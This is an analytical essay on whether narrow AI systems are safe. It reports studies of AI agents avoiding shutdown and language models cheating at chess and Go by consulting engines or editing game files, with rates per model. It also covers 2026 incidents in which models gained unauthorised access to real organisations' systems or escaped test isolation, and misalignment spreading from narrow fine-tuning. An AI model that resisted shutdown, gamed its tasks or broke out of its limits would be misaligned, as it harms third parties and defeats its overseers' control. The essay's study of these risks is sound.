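Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objects that predictions like Omohundro's assume one design, a logical reasoner that has explicit goals and maximizes a utility function. Nobody had built a general system of that kind, whereas about seven billion humans were examples of a more flexible design, in which many weak constraints interact. This objection is a reason not to call the drives inevitable. But the numerical example requires only that a system favour the option with the better result, whether logic or a neural network produces the ranking.

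Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, complained that much of the case for existential risk rested on "mere logical possibility" and ignored existing technology. They wrote that recent progress had all been in narrow, specialized tasks, but that description of the field is now out of date. They were right that systems like AlphaGo showed no sign of Omohundro's drives. But those systems can't represent an off switch, so their lack of such drives is poor evidence about systems that can.

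The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different final goals to lead to the same instrumental ones, is weaker than its supporters suggest. In his view, randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards certain choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the case of shutdown needs no such statistical argument when a goal requires the system to keep running, because stopping early then means, by definition, achieving less of that goal. But it grants that this shows only that the system has an incentive to avoid shutdown, not that it will act on it. How strong the incentive is, and what else the system cares about, remain open questions.

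### How shutdown could become part of the game

A chess program could gain the option of resisting shutdown by planning with a model of the outside world. Suppose a robot has a camera, an arm that it controls directly, and a learned model like MuZero's, but trained on events in a room as well as on chess. The model could learn that no more wins follow when a person reaches for the plug. The search could then compare a future in which the arm moves a chess piece with one in which it blocks the person's hand. If the search could choose only chess moves, and separate software moved the arm to carry them out, the robot still could not choose to block the hand.

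General language models may already be able to represent a shutdown, since their training text includes writing about switches and computers. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a set of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. Clearer instructions greatly reduced this avoidance, so the result is weak evidence that the models have a settled aim to stay on.

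Trial-and-error training could produce a similar result in a system that never represents its shutdown. A program might train on real games in a club where someone turns off the computers at closing time, with every interrupted game counted as a loss. If a slow style of play wins 90% of finished games but closing time interrupts 10% of its games, it wins 81% overall. A quicker style that always finishes and wins 89.1% of its games does better. These are the same figures as for allowing and blocking the switch, respectively.

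Training that strengthens whatever led to wins would gradually favour quick play. The network would not need to represent the club, the closing time or the switch. Every move would be legal, and anyone who inspected the search would find only chess. The Utrecht post's claim that outside strategies are impossible "by definition" therefore applies to what a program can plan, but not to every effect that training can select. The effect is harmless in this example because chess moves can do little except make a game shorter or longer. It would also disappear if the trainers discarded interrupted games, since slow play would then have the better record.

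Thorstad describes a case in which trained agents learned to delay the end of a game. Carissa Cullen and colleagues had agents collect coins on small grids, where stepping on one of the squares presses a button that delays shutdown. In one example the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the extra time lets it reach a second coin. Agents with standard training often learn to press the button. Reward for collecting coins was enough to teach this behaviour, although the agents were not escaping the game, since the designers had put the button within their reach.

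Cullen and colleagues also tested a remedy. They compared each agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length, and rewarded it for choosing randomly between short and long games. The agents learned to collect coins well without favouring longer games. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance, because an agent can often do more good in a longer game, and that the loss grows with the number of coins the agent could have reached.

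Training might even make a system value staying on for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a hypothetical person whose final aim is for an agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown serve that aim, so the agent may come to treat them as rewarding in themselves. It then has an incentive to stay on and keep taking such steps without ever completing the last one.

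### Whom the chess robot was meant to describe

Omohundro's chess robot is a general system with a narrow goal. It can model the effects of its actions on the world, learn about banks, and redesign itself. Omohundro was writing about "sufficiently advanced" systems, not chess engines, and said he chose chess because the goal is easy to understand and seems harmless.

Omohundro did invite the other reading, though. He told the Memphis audience that his conclusions covered all the systems discussed at the conference, which he said would converge on the same architecture through learning and self-improvement. He later extended the drives to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and bacteria. The link in his *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014) shows that the publisher's press release for his 2014 journal article on the subject had "chess robots to cause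 judgment day" in its web address. The Utrecht author therefore had some excuse for thinking that Omohundro wanted people to fear simple chess algorithms.

That broader claim is weakest in its step from a program that plays chess to one that improves itself in the way Omohundro describes. AlphaZero improved enormously through self-play, but people wrote the training procedure, and the program could not choose to change its own code or buy more chips. Omohundro gives good reasons why a system that could make such choices might make them, but he doesn't show how a chess search would acquire that ability.

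His argument still shows that a harmless goal doesn't guarantee a harmless machine. A system that meets the three assumptions and has no competing goals has reason to guard its off switch just to win at chess, even if it plays badly. The Utrecht reply is right about chess engines because they don't meet those assumptions. People can check this without understanding what a network has learned, by finding out what information reaches the program, what its model covers, what its outputs control, and which results its training rewarded. These are facts about the design and the training set-up, so KataGo's unreadable weights and unexpected blunders don't cast doubt on them. But the check applies only to the program as connected and trained at the time, so anyone who later gives it a camera, an arm or a different reward has to repeat it.

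## What happens when a player can reach outside the game?

A list of what a program's outputs control can be incomplete, because every legal move also changes something in the computer running the program, or in the room if the player is a robot. Several narrow programs have had effects that their makers did not list.

### Effects that the rules don't mention

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students entered ordinary search programs, but one entry won many of its games by crashing the opposing programs (Lehman, Clune et al., *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2018).

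That entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many slightly different versions of a program, tests them, and bases the next generation on the ones that did best. The network received the board and returned the coordinates of its move, which could be extremely large numbers. Versions that immediately chose a very distant square won often, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and forfeited the match.

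The network's moves affected its opponents' memory, but the network had no representation of that memory. It received only the board as input, so it could not compute that a distant move would crash an opponent's program. The algorithm favoured distant moves only because they won. The damage was limited to a few crashed student programs, and the trick needed an infinite board, since a 19 by 19 grid has no distant squares.

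In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a similar method on Atari games. Their network had about 1.7 million weights, received the last four screen images and chose joystick actions. In each round they made 798 variants by adding random noise to the weights, let each one play, and averaged the best 50. In Q\*bert, a platform-hopping game, one trained network finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The platforms blinked, the second level never started, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The previous record for a program was about 24,000. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the original developers of Q\*bert had not known about the bug.

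The network exploited a bug in the game that it could trigger with ordinary joystick movements, and this corrupted only the score. Its input showed the platforms blinking, but it had no access to the code. It failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in how they started, so it had probably learned a sequence of hops that sometimes worked and nothing more general about the bug.

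How far an effect like this can spread depends on what the system's outputs control. GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code, is also narrow, but its output is code that runs on a computer. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which a repaired program's score depended on how closely its output matched correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted those files, and because of how the test worked, it and all its competitors then received perfect scores.

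A channel can also be missing from the design. Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. When he disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because the evolved circuit relied on electromagnetic coupling with those parts, which a circuit diagram would not show. The algorithm could use this coupling because it could rearrange the hardware itself, whereas training a Go program changes only the weights in its networks.

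### The robot in Moscow

In July 2022, a chess robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at the Moscow Open. AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes a video in which the robot captures a piece, and its gripper closes on the boy's finger when he reaches in to play. Four adults rushed in and struggled to free him. The Moscow Chess Federation had rented the robot, and its president said it had appeared at many earlier events without incident. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger* (2022), the boy returned the next day with his finger in a cast and finished the tournament.

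The chess program did not need to represent fingers for the arm to injure one. A chess search outputs a move, and other software moves the arm. The gripper presumably closed on whatever was at the spot where a piece was supposed to be. Even a legal move can therefore injure someone if the machinery that carries it out is capable of causing injury. A much weaker chess program connected to the same arm would have been just as dangerous, and the harm could extend only as far as the arm could reach.

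A vice-president of the Chess Federation of Russia, quoted by IBTimes, said the boy had apparently broken the safety rules by moving before the robot had finished. If so, the robot's safety depended on a child remembering to wait. A gripper too weak to break a bone would have protected him even when he moved too soon.

### Language models that cheat at chess

Researchers often have a language model enter its moves through a tool that can do much more. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told several models to beat Stockfish, the conventional chess program. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line, which also let them run other commands on the test computer. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 readily cheated, either by getting moves from Stockfish or by overwriting the game's files. GPT-4o and Claude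 3.5 Sonnet cheated only when the researchers prompted them to.

A chess engine chooses only among legal moves, so it cannot alter the game. For these models, a chess move was one of many commands they could give. They also had a way to predict what the other commands would do, because language models train on a lot of text about files, programs and chess engines. The tic-tac-toe network had crashed its opponents without any representation of their memory, but a model that gets its next move from another program is using something it can describe.

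Morris names the models that cheated but doesn't say how often. *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) gives rates for a related test. Malmqvist described a game of tic-tac-toe to three models, in a position where the opponent threatened to win on two lines and the model could block only one. The model could make a move, edit the game's files or leave. No game existed, so Malmqvist recorded only each model's stated choice. o1's answer was to edit the files in 17.5% of cases, R1's in 27.5% and o3-mini's in 37.1%.

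Those percentages are averages over six introductions, so they depend heavily on which ones Malmqvist chose. With no introduction, all three models always made a legal move. When the introduction described a tic-tac-toe player that aims to win, o3-mini edited the files 6% of the time and the other two never did. When it described a player that always finds "a creative way to win", the combined rate was 77.3%. An introduction about never considering a losing move led the models to quit in more than half of all cases, which avoids losing. Malmqvist calls the results alarming, but a model might reasonably take "creative" as permission to edit the files in a game that nobody can win honestly.

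Phan, Yang and colleagues (*CheatBench*, 2026) tested how much this kind of ambiguity matters by repeating a 2026 experiment by Dean Valentine, in which models played Stockfish on a computer that also gave them access to a chess engine. In the original instructions, the stated aim was to measure the models' ability to beat the "best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, so that the stated aim was to measure chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra then used the engine in 3 of 20 games, down from 18, and Claude Fable 5.1 in none, down from 6.

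Their explanation is that no language model can beat the best chess programs by its own play, so a model with the original instructions can't tell what the researchers want. Palisade also asked for a win against Stockfish, so the same objection applies to its experiment. The explanation accounts for much of the cheating, but not for the three games in which GPT-6 Astra still used the engine.

In their own test, Phan and colleagues gave models winning positions, 30 in chess and 20 in Go, and told them they were playing another model in a tournament meant to evaluate their playing ability. The opponent was really Stockfish or KataGo. The models could look through the game software's files, one of which revealed a service that would rank possible moves. Asking the service for help or altering the game counted as cheating, even if the attempt failed, but reading the file did not.

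| Model | Cheating at chess and Go | Average over all ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |

The other nine kinds of task include mathematics, writing and protein design. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at the board games but cheated every time in five of the other kinds, so anyone who tested it only on games would have badly misjudged it. Phan and colleagues warn that even a low overall score shows only that a model did not take the particular opportunities to cheat that they planted.

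The rules never mentioned engines, and the instructions encouraged the models to look around the files, so a critic could say the models were never clearly told to play unaided. Phan and colleagues reply that a player in a tournament can be expected to know not to use one. When they added a plain reminder to the chess games that the model should solve the problem itself, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 never cheated, but Muse Spark 1.3 still cheated in 27% of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 73%. Unclear expectations therefore can't fully explain why Muse Spark and Gemini cheated.

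The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often it cheats. When Phan and colleagues replaced each developer's own software with a general-purpose alternative, Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate in the board games rose from 50% to 94%, while Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14%. A rate measured in one set-up can therefore change when someone runs the same model in another.

GPT-6 Astra took part in StarSkirmish, an ongoing contest in which AI models write bots to play the strategy game StarCraft. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that the model fell behind and, in the middle of the tournament, tried to use a bot that a person had written. A Kotaku report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) gives the same account. The bots are narrow programs that can only play StarCraft,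 but the model that writes them has to work with files and code, so it can find other people's.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5's average of 11% is consistent with that. But earlier, in July, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that all five of the leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

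### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Cheating at chess on a test computer harms nobody because the researchers have isolated the computer from other systems. In 2026, that isolation failed several times in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August, the company found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of what had led the models to do this.

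The tests were a kind of game in which a model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had misconfigured them, leaving the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions. Four models took part in seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

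Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between models. The models attacked real systems as they kept trying to retrieve the secret text. Anthropic blames both recklessness, a willingness to continue with a task even when that could do harm, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

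The three models that Anthropic studied closely differed a good deal:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- **An internal research model** concluded at first that it was on a copy of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised that the systems were real, though in most reruns it continued, so the outcome may have been luck.
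- **Claude Mythos 5** repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Stronger hints in the reruns made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

At one stage Claude Mythos 5 also looked for money to buy something it needed for the task. Money was an instrumental goal, as it was for Omohundro's chess robot, and the model could represent that goal and act on it.

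Anthropic was assessing its own models, and some of its evidence is hard to interpret. In July it suggested that the models attacked because they believed everything was simulated, but it withdrew this in September, saying that what a model writes about its beliefs is not a reliable guide to them. The finding on concealment also needs qualifying, because Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic has given METR, which evaluates AI systems, wide access for an independent investigation.

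In a simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This makes it hard to say how they would behave on the real internet.

A barrier around a general model can fail because someone sets it up badly, because the model gets through it, or because someone removes it on purpose. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Phan and colleagues add that those models went on to breach a separate company, and that OpenAI named the pursuit of a higher score as a contributing cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude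 Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### The same mistake with a Go program

If a computer running KataGo had an open internet connection, the program would still choose only among 361 points and a pass. Its input doesn't show that the connection exists, none of its moves can use it, and its search follows only sequences of moves on the board. Leaving it running for 34 hours would produce a more thorough analysis of the position. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was connected to a network throughout the match, but its search could use the connection only to have positions evaluated.

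An open connection could still cause trouble in other ways. An intruder might take over the computer, but that danger would come from the intruder and would be the same if the computer ran a spreadsheet. A Go program might also learn something like the tic-tac-toe trick if it trained against opponents that crashed in certain legal positions and its trainers counted each crash as a win. It would then steer towards those positions and crash some opponents.

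In Phan and colleagues' Go games, language models played against KataGo, a far stronger Go player. The language models could read files, send requests and ask for help with their next move, while KataGo could only place a stone or pass.

### Narrow training on a general model

Developers often train a general model for a single job by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. This does not make the model as safe as a Go program, because it can still accept and produce any text, and the new training may change how it behaves on subjects that the examples never mentioned.

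Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a case of this, now called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to a wide range of questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Bad advice in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than the flawed code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and people checking the training examples are more likely to miss the subtle errors.

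In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers on a set of test questions from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

In the same experiment, the researchers tried to repair the fine-tuned model. They took a direction in the original model's activations that corresponds to honesty and shifted the fine-tuned model's activations along it as the model wrote. The honesty score rose to between 74% and 80%, depending on the method, higher than before the fine-tuning. But the model still gave misaligned answers 21% to 24% of the time, so making it more honest undid only about half of the damage.

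The damage is also uneven, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Some questions draw far worse answers than others, and the model's activations on a question before fine-tuning help to predict how badly it will answer afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations in similar directions on the training examples and on unrelated test questions. This suggests that the effect spreads because the model uses many of the same internal features for financial advice as for everything else, so training that changes them for one subject changes them for others. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules, but found no strong case where a model learned the same narrow examples equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

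KataGo had almost the opposite problem, since what it learned about defending rings of stones did not carry over even to slightly different rings.

Minor cheating can spread in a similar way when it is rewarded. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Carson Denison and colleagues rewarded language models for simple kinds of gaming and found that some of this behaviour carried over to tampering with the reward itself. They also cite Richard Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained models in environments with deliberate weaknesses. In later simulated tests, these models attacked third parties' systems to get higher rewards.

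The harm in all these experiments came from bad advice, flawed code or a reward for cheating, so they give no reason to expect that fine-tuning a language model on honest games of chess would make it dangerous. But the resulting model could still read a file or write a command if someone connected it to a computer, so its makers would need to test it on much more than chess.

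## Are narrow systems outside games equally safe?

A Go program is narrow, and its mistakes can only lose a game. Many other narrow systems work in domains where mistakes are expensive or deadly. A program that can do only one thing is still dangerous if that thing is selling billions of dollars of securities or warning a government of a missile attack.

Even game programs do some harm when money is at stake. Poker sites ban bots, but people run them anyway and take money from opponents who think they are playing a person. In 2019 partypoker reported that it had closed 277 bot accounts in four months and confiscated about $735,000 to return to players. In 2024 Bloomberg described how a group that began with students in Omsk, Siberia, had turned poker bots into a business. The bot in such a fraud still only folds, calls or raises, while its operator opens the account, hides the bot from the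 site and withdraws the winnings.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Poker-bot fraud is misuse, because a person intends the harm and the program does what that person wants. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, and people can still stop the system or repair it afterwards. They have no clear way to do either in a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues list malicious use separately from malfunctions, and count both ordinary unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions.

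The difference between an accident and a loss of control is whether people can still stop the system, not how much damage it does. If a faulty program opens the gates of a dam and the flood drowns people in a town, that is an accident, because the engineers can switch the program off the same afternoon. A program that only spread copies of itself across the internet might be a loss of control, even with hardly any victims.

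A system needs much less to do harm through misuse or an accident than to cause a catastrophe by itself, because people supply some of what it lacks. People who misuse a system supply the motive and often the competence. In an accident, people have usually connected a limited program to something powerful, as the makers of Wiener's imagined war-game machine did.

### Designing molecules and viruses

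Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, prepared for a Swiss arms-control conference in 2021 by asking what harm their software could do. The software proposed new molecules and normally penalised those it predicted to be toxic. The researchers made it reward predicted toxicity instead. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the software generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that it predicted to be more toxic.

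Like the reversed sign that would have made Samuel's program learn give-away checkers, this change required no new abilities. Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before" (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*).

Nobody made any of the molecules, so the experiment shows how easily people can redirect such a model but provides little evidence of how poisonous its proposals were. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, describe the experiment as a wake-up call but point out that methods for making the traditional agents are already known and partly published. A poisoner would find it easier to use those than to develop a method for a new compound. Their caution carries some weight because one of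 them, Cédric Invernizzi, also co-authored the published experiment.

A poison also doesn't spread from one victim to the next. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that AI tools could already design toxins but that the threat would probably remain local. A virus could do far more damage, but the committee found the tools much less capable with viruses. They might predict a few specific features related to a pathogen's harmfulness, but none could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train a tool to do so.

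Part of that finding soon went out of date. *Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management* describes how King and colleagues used AI models trained on genomes to design complete viruses, 16 of which worked when tested. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the researchers used a natural virus as their template, so the result is still some way from designing a new human disease. But it shows that AI can now design a complete working genome, though a very small one.

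Other assessments have tried to count the risky tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that an earlier index of 57 leading tools put 13 in its category of highest concern and marked another 15 for case-by-case review. Bengio and colleagues report that 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential (8 of the 13) were fully open source. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. These figures describe what the tools might help someone do and how easily that person could get them, not how likely an attack is.

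The tools also remain limited, according to Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), which found steady but incremental progress up to the spring of 2026. Large biological models still did badly on cases unlike their training data, especially when predicting what mutations do to viruses. Single-purpose tools continued to beat them at specific tasks.

A design tool is safer than its most alarming output suggests, mainly because a design is only information. A person has to make the molecule or organism and test whether it works. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) makes this point and describes a US policy of 5 November 2026 that relies on it. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must now buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the sequence. The policy puts the duty on suppliers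 and customers, and not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

This kind of screening works like a limit on scope, since it can stop a dangerous design from being made even if nobody understands the model that produced it. But the policy covers only federally funded buyers, and Teran reports that analysts worry AI tools could design working sequences that don't resemble any on existing watchlists.

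Like a Go program, a design tool takes in one kind of problem and returns a candidate answer, which it has no means of carrying out. But a design for a pathogen might help someone who wants to hurt people, whereas a Go move cannot.

### Trading programs that did as they were told

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Pengelly's *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash* reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 998.5 points, beginning at about 2:45 p.m. It closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

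The two US market regulators concluded that a mutual fund's automated sale was the main trigger of the flash crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, in about 20 minutes. The fund was apparently trying to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

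The selling program was narrow, and its rule fits on one line. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* gives it as

contracts to sell this minute = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

The program took no account of price or time. Its designers presumably expected high volume to mean plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when frightened traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 40,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 3,600 in the next. If other traders quickly resell those contracts and push the volume to 80,000, the program then sells 7,200, even though the price is falling and nobody wants to keep them. The regulators found that high-speed trading firms had been buying and reselling contracts among themselves within seconds. A five-second automatic pause on the futures exchange gave buyers time to return.

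Pengelly notes that some market participants disputed the regulators' findings, and a single sale can hardly explain everything that happened in a nervous market. Still, no part of the program was hard to understand. It contained no trained network, and anyone could have predicted its next order from the previous minute's volume. But its users failed to foresee how the rule and the market would affect each other.

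Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had a different kind of accident on 1 August 2012, which the Securities and Exchange Commission described in a 2013 order. When Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, a technician missed one. A signal meant for the new software activated an old, disused function on that server. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill a customer's order, but Knight had moved the code that kept count years earlier, so the server kept trading.

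In about 45 minutes, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses. Wiener had warned that people might understand a fast machine only after it had done its damage.

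Investors soon had to rescue Knight, and another trading firm later acquired it. Its accident and the flash crash were serious, but people could pause the exchange or disconnect the servers. Neither program could prevent that or represent the possibility of being stopped.

### Bundy's argument about dumb machines

Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the danger from AI lies in cases like these. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), he argues that people should worry about machines that are too dumb, not too smart. He wrote that AI systems tend to have very high expertise in very narrow areas and none elsewhere. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, couldn't move the pieces on a physical board.

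The harm comes from people trusting narrow systems with cases outside their competence. A human who plays Go brilliantly is likely to be clever in other ways, and people mistakenly expect the same of a Go program. Bundy's examples are a medical program that recommends the wrong treatment for a disease it was never built to diagnose, and a self-driving car that crashes in a situation its makers did not anticipate. Such failures threaten individuals but not humanity. Bundy proposed that AI systems contain a model of their own limits, so that they can warn users when a case falls outside them.

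Bundy thought a dumb machine could threaten humanity in one case, if people gave it the power to release weapons of mass destruction. He believed the United States had come close to this with the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan proposed in 1983. Satellites would have detected a Soviet missile launch, and lasers in space would have destroyed the missiles within seconds, too quickly for any person to approve the decision. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that would start the war the system was meant to prevent.

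Bundy mentions that a rising moon and a flock of geese had already triggered missile-warning systems, and that people had recognised the errors in time. In September 1983, six months after Reagan's proposal, a Soviet satellite system reported several American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust.

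These warning systems were about as narrow as a checkers program. They detected one kind of event and had no model of what a war is. Petrov could doubt the report partly because he knew that a real first strike would probably involve far more than a handful of missiles. The system had no way to represent that knowledge.

Human review of an AI system's output protects people only if the reviewer really checks it, an issue central to a dispute about AI-assisted targeting. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI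 to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

In both accounts, software supplies information and people make the final decision, but the accounts disagree about how thoroughly people reviewed the software's output. If the officers' account is correct, 20 seconds was enough time to approve the system's judgement but not to test it. That would be the mistake Bundy described, with lethal consequences. Commanders would also have decided how many errors to accept, and no warning built into the software could correct that decision.

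Bundy expected AI to remain "a zoo of highly-diverse, AI machines", each suited to its own task, and did not expect general intelligence any time soon. Since then, general models have learned to write software, prove theorems and operate other programs, so his reason for setting aside the danger from smart machines is now much weaker. His warning about narrow machines doesn't depend on that forecast and is still sound.

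It leaves out some of the ways narrow systems cause harm. The drug-discovery software was working within its competence when it proposed toxic molecules, and it was dangerous because it worked well. The selling program in the flash crash, which Bundy cites as a similar problem, wasn't outside its limits either. Its rule was a bad one for a falling market, and checking only whether it was selling the right contracts would not have revealed the problem.

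### Which harms could reach existential scale?

Most of these systems could not come close to causing an existential catastrophe. A trading failure could at worst cause a financial crisis, which can ruin many lives but leaves people able to rebuild. A targeting system can kill a great many people, but it would have to help start or widen a much larger war to put humanity at risk. The two plausible routes to such a catastrophe are an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm.

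The pandemic route needs skilled people at nearly every step. Someone has to want a catastrophe, choose a design, make it, test it and release it. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by O'Prey and Teran, describes a 2025 exercise in which senior officials and experts worked through a fictional attack. In the scenario, an extremist group used AI to help engineer a virus that infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million. Such a pandemic would be among the worst disasters in history, but it would kill less than 1% of humanity. An existential catastrophe would require something far worse, or a collapse from which the survivors never recovered.

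Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which a narrow, unintelligent program might contribute to an existential catastrophe. This would require a great deal of human action beforehand, but governments have already built the weapons. If one of them also let a warning system launch them without human approval, a single error could cause the catastrophe, perhaps with no further human action.

Researchers at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they concluded that extinction is possible but extremely difficult to bring about. They considered nuclear war an unlikely way to kill everyone and pandemics a bigger threat. But existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, so this finding doesn't rule out a nuclear war that permanently ruins survivors'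 prospects.

| Narrow system | Worst plausible route | Human action it needs | Existential scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker bot | Fraud | Someone runs it and collects the money | No |
| Trading program | Financial crisis | A firm lets it trade and fails to stop it | No |
| Molecule-design model | Poisoning | Someone makes and releases a compound | Very unlikely |
| Biological design tool | Engineered pandemic | Skilled work from design to release | Possible, but difficult |
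| Targeting system | Strikes that widen a war | People approve strikes and escalate | Only through a larger war |
| Warning system with launch authority | Nuclear war after a false alarm | People build the weapons and give up their veto | Possible |

Even if a nuclear warning system launched missiles by mistake, and the missiles did irreversible harm, this need not be a loss of control in the sense that worries many AI researchers. The system would not be undermining human oversight by hiding its error or resisting repair, and an engineer could switch it off a minute later.

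An accident has to do its damage before people intervene, so pauses, vetoes and off switches are good protection against it. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that a system that had taken control would have no such deadline, because people would probably never get control back. RAND's question of whether a pathogen or a nuclear war could kill everybody would then matter much less. The argument has force, but it assumes a system able to seize control and keep it, and no trading program or missile detector has the breadth to do that.

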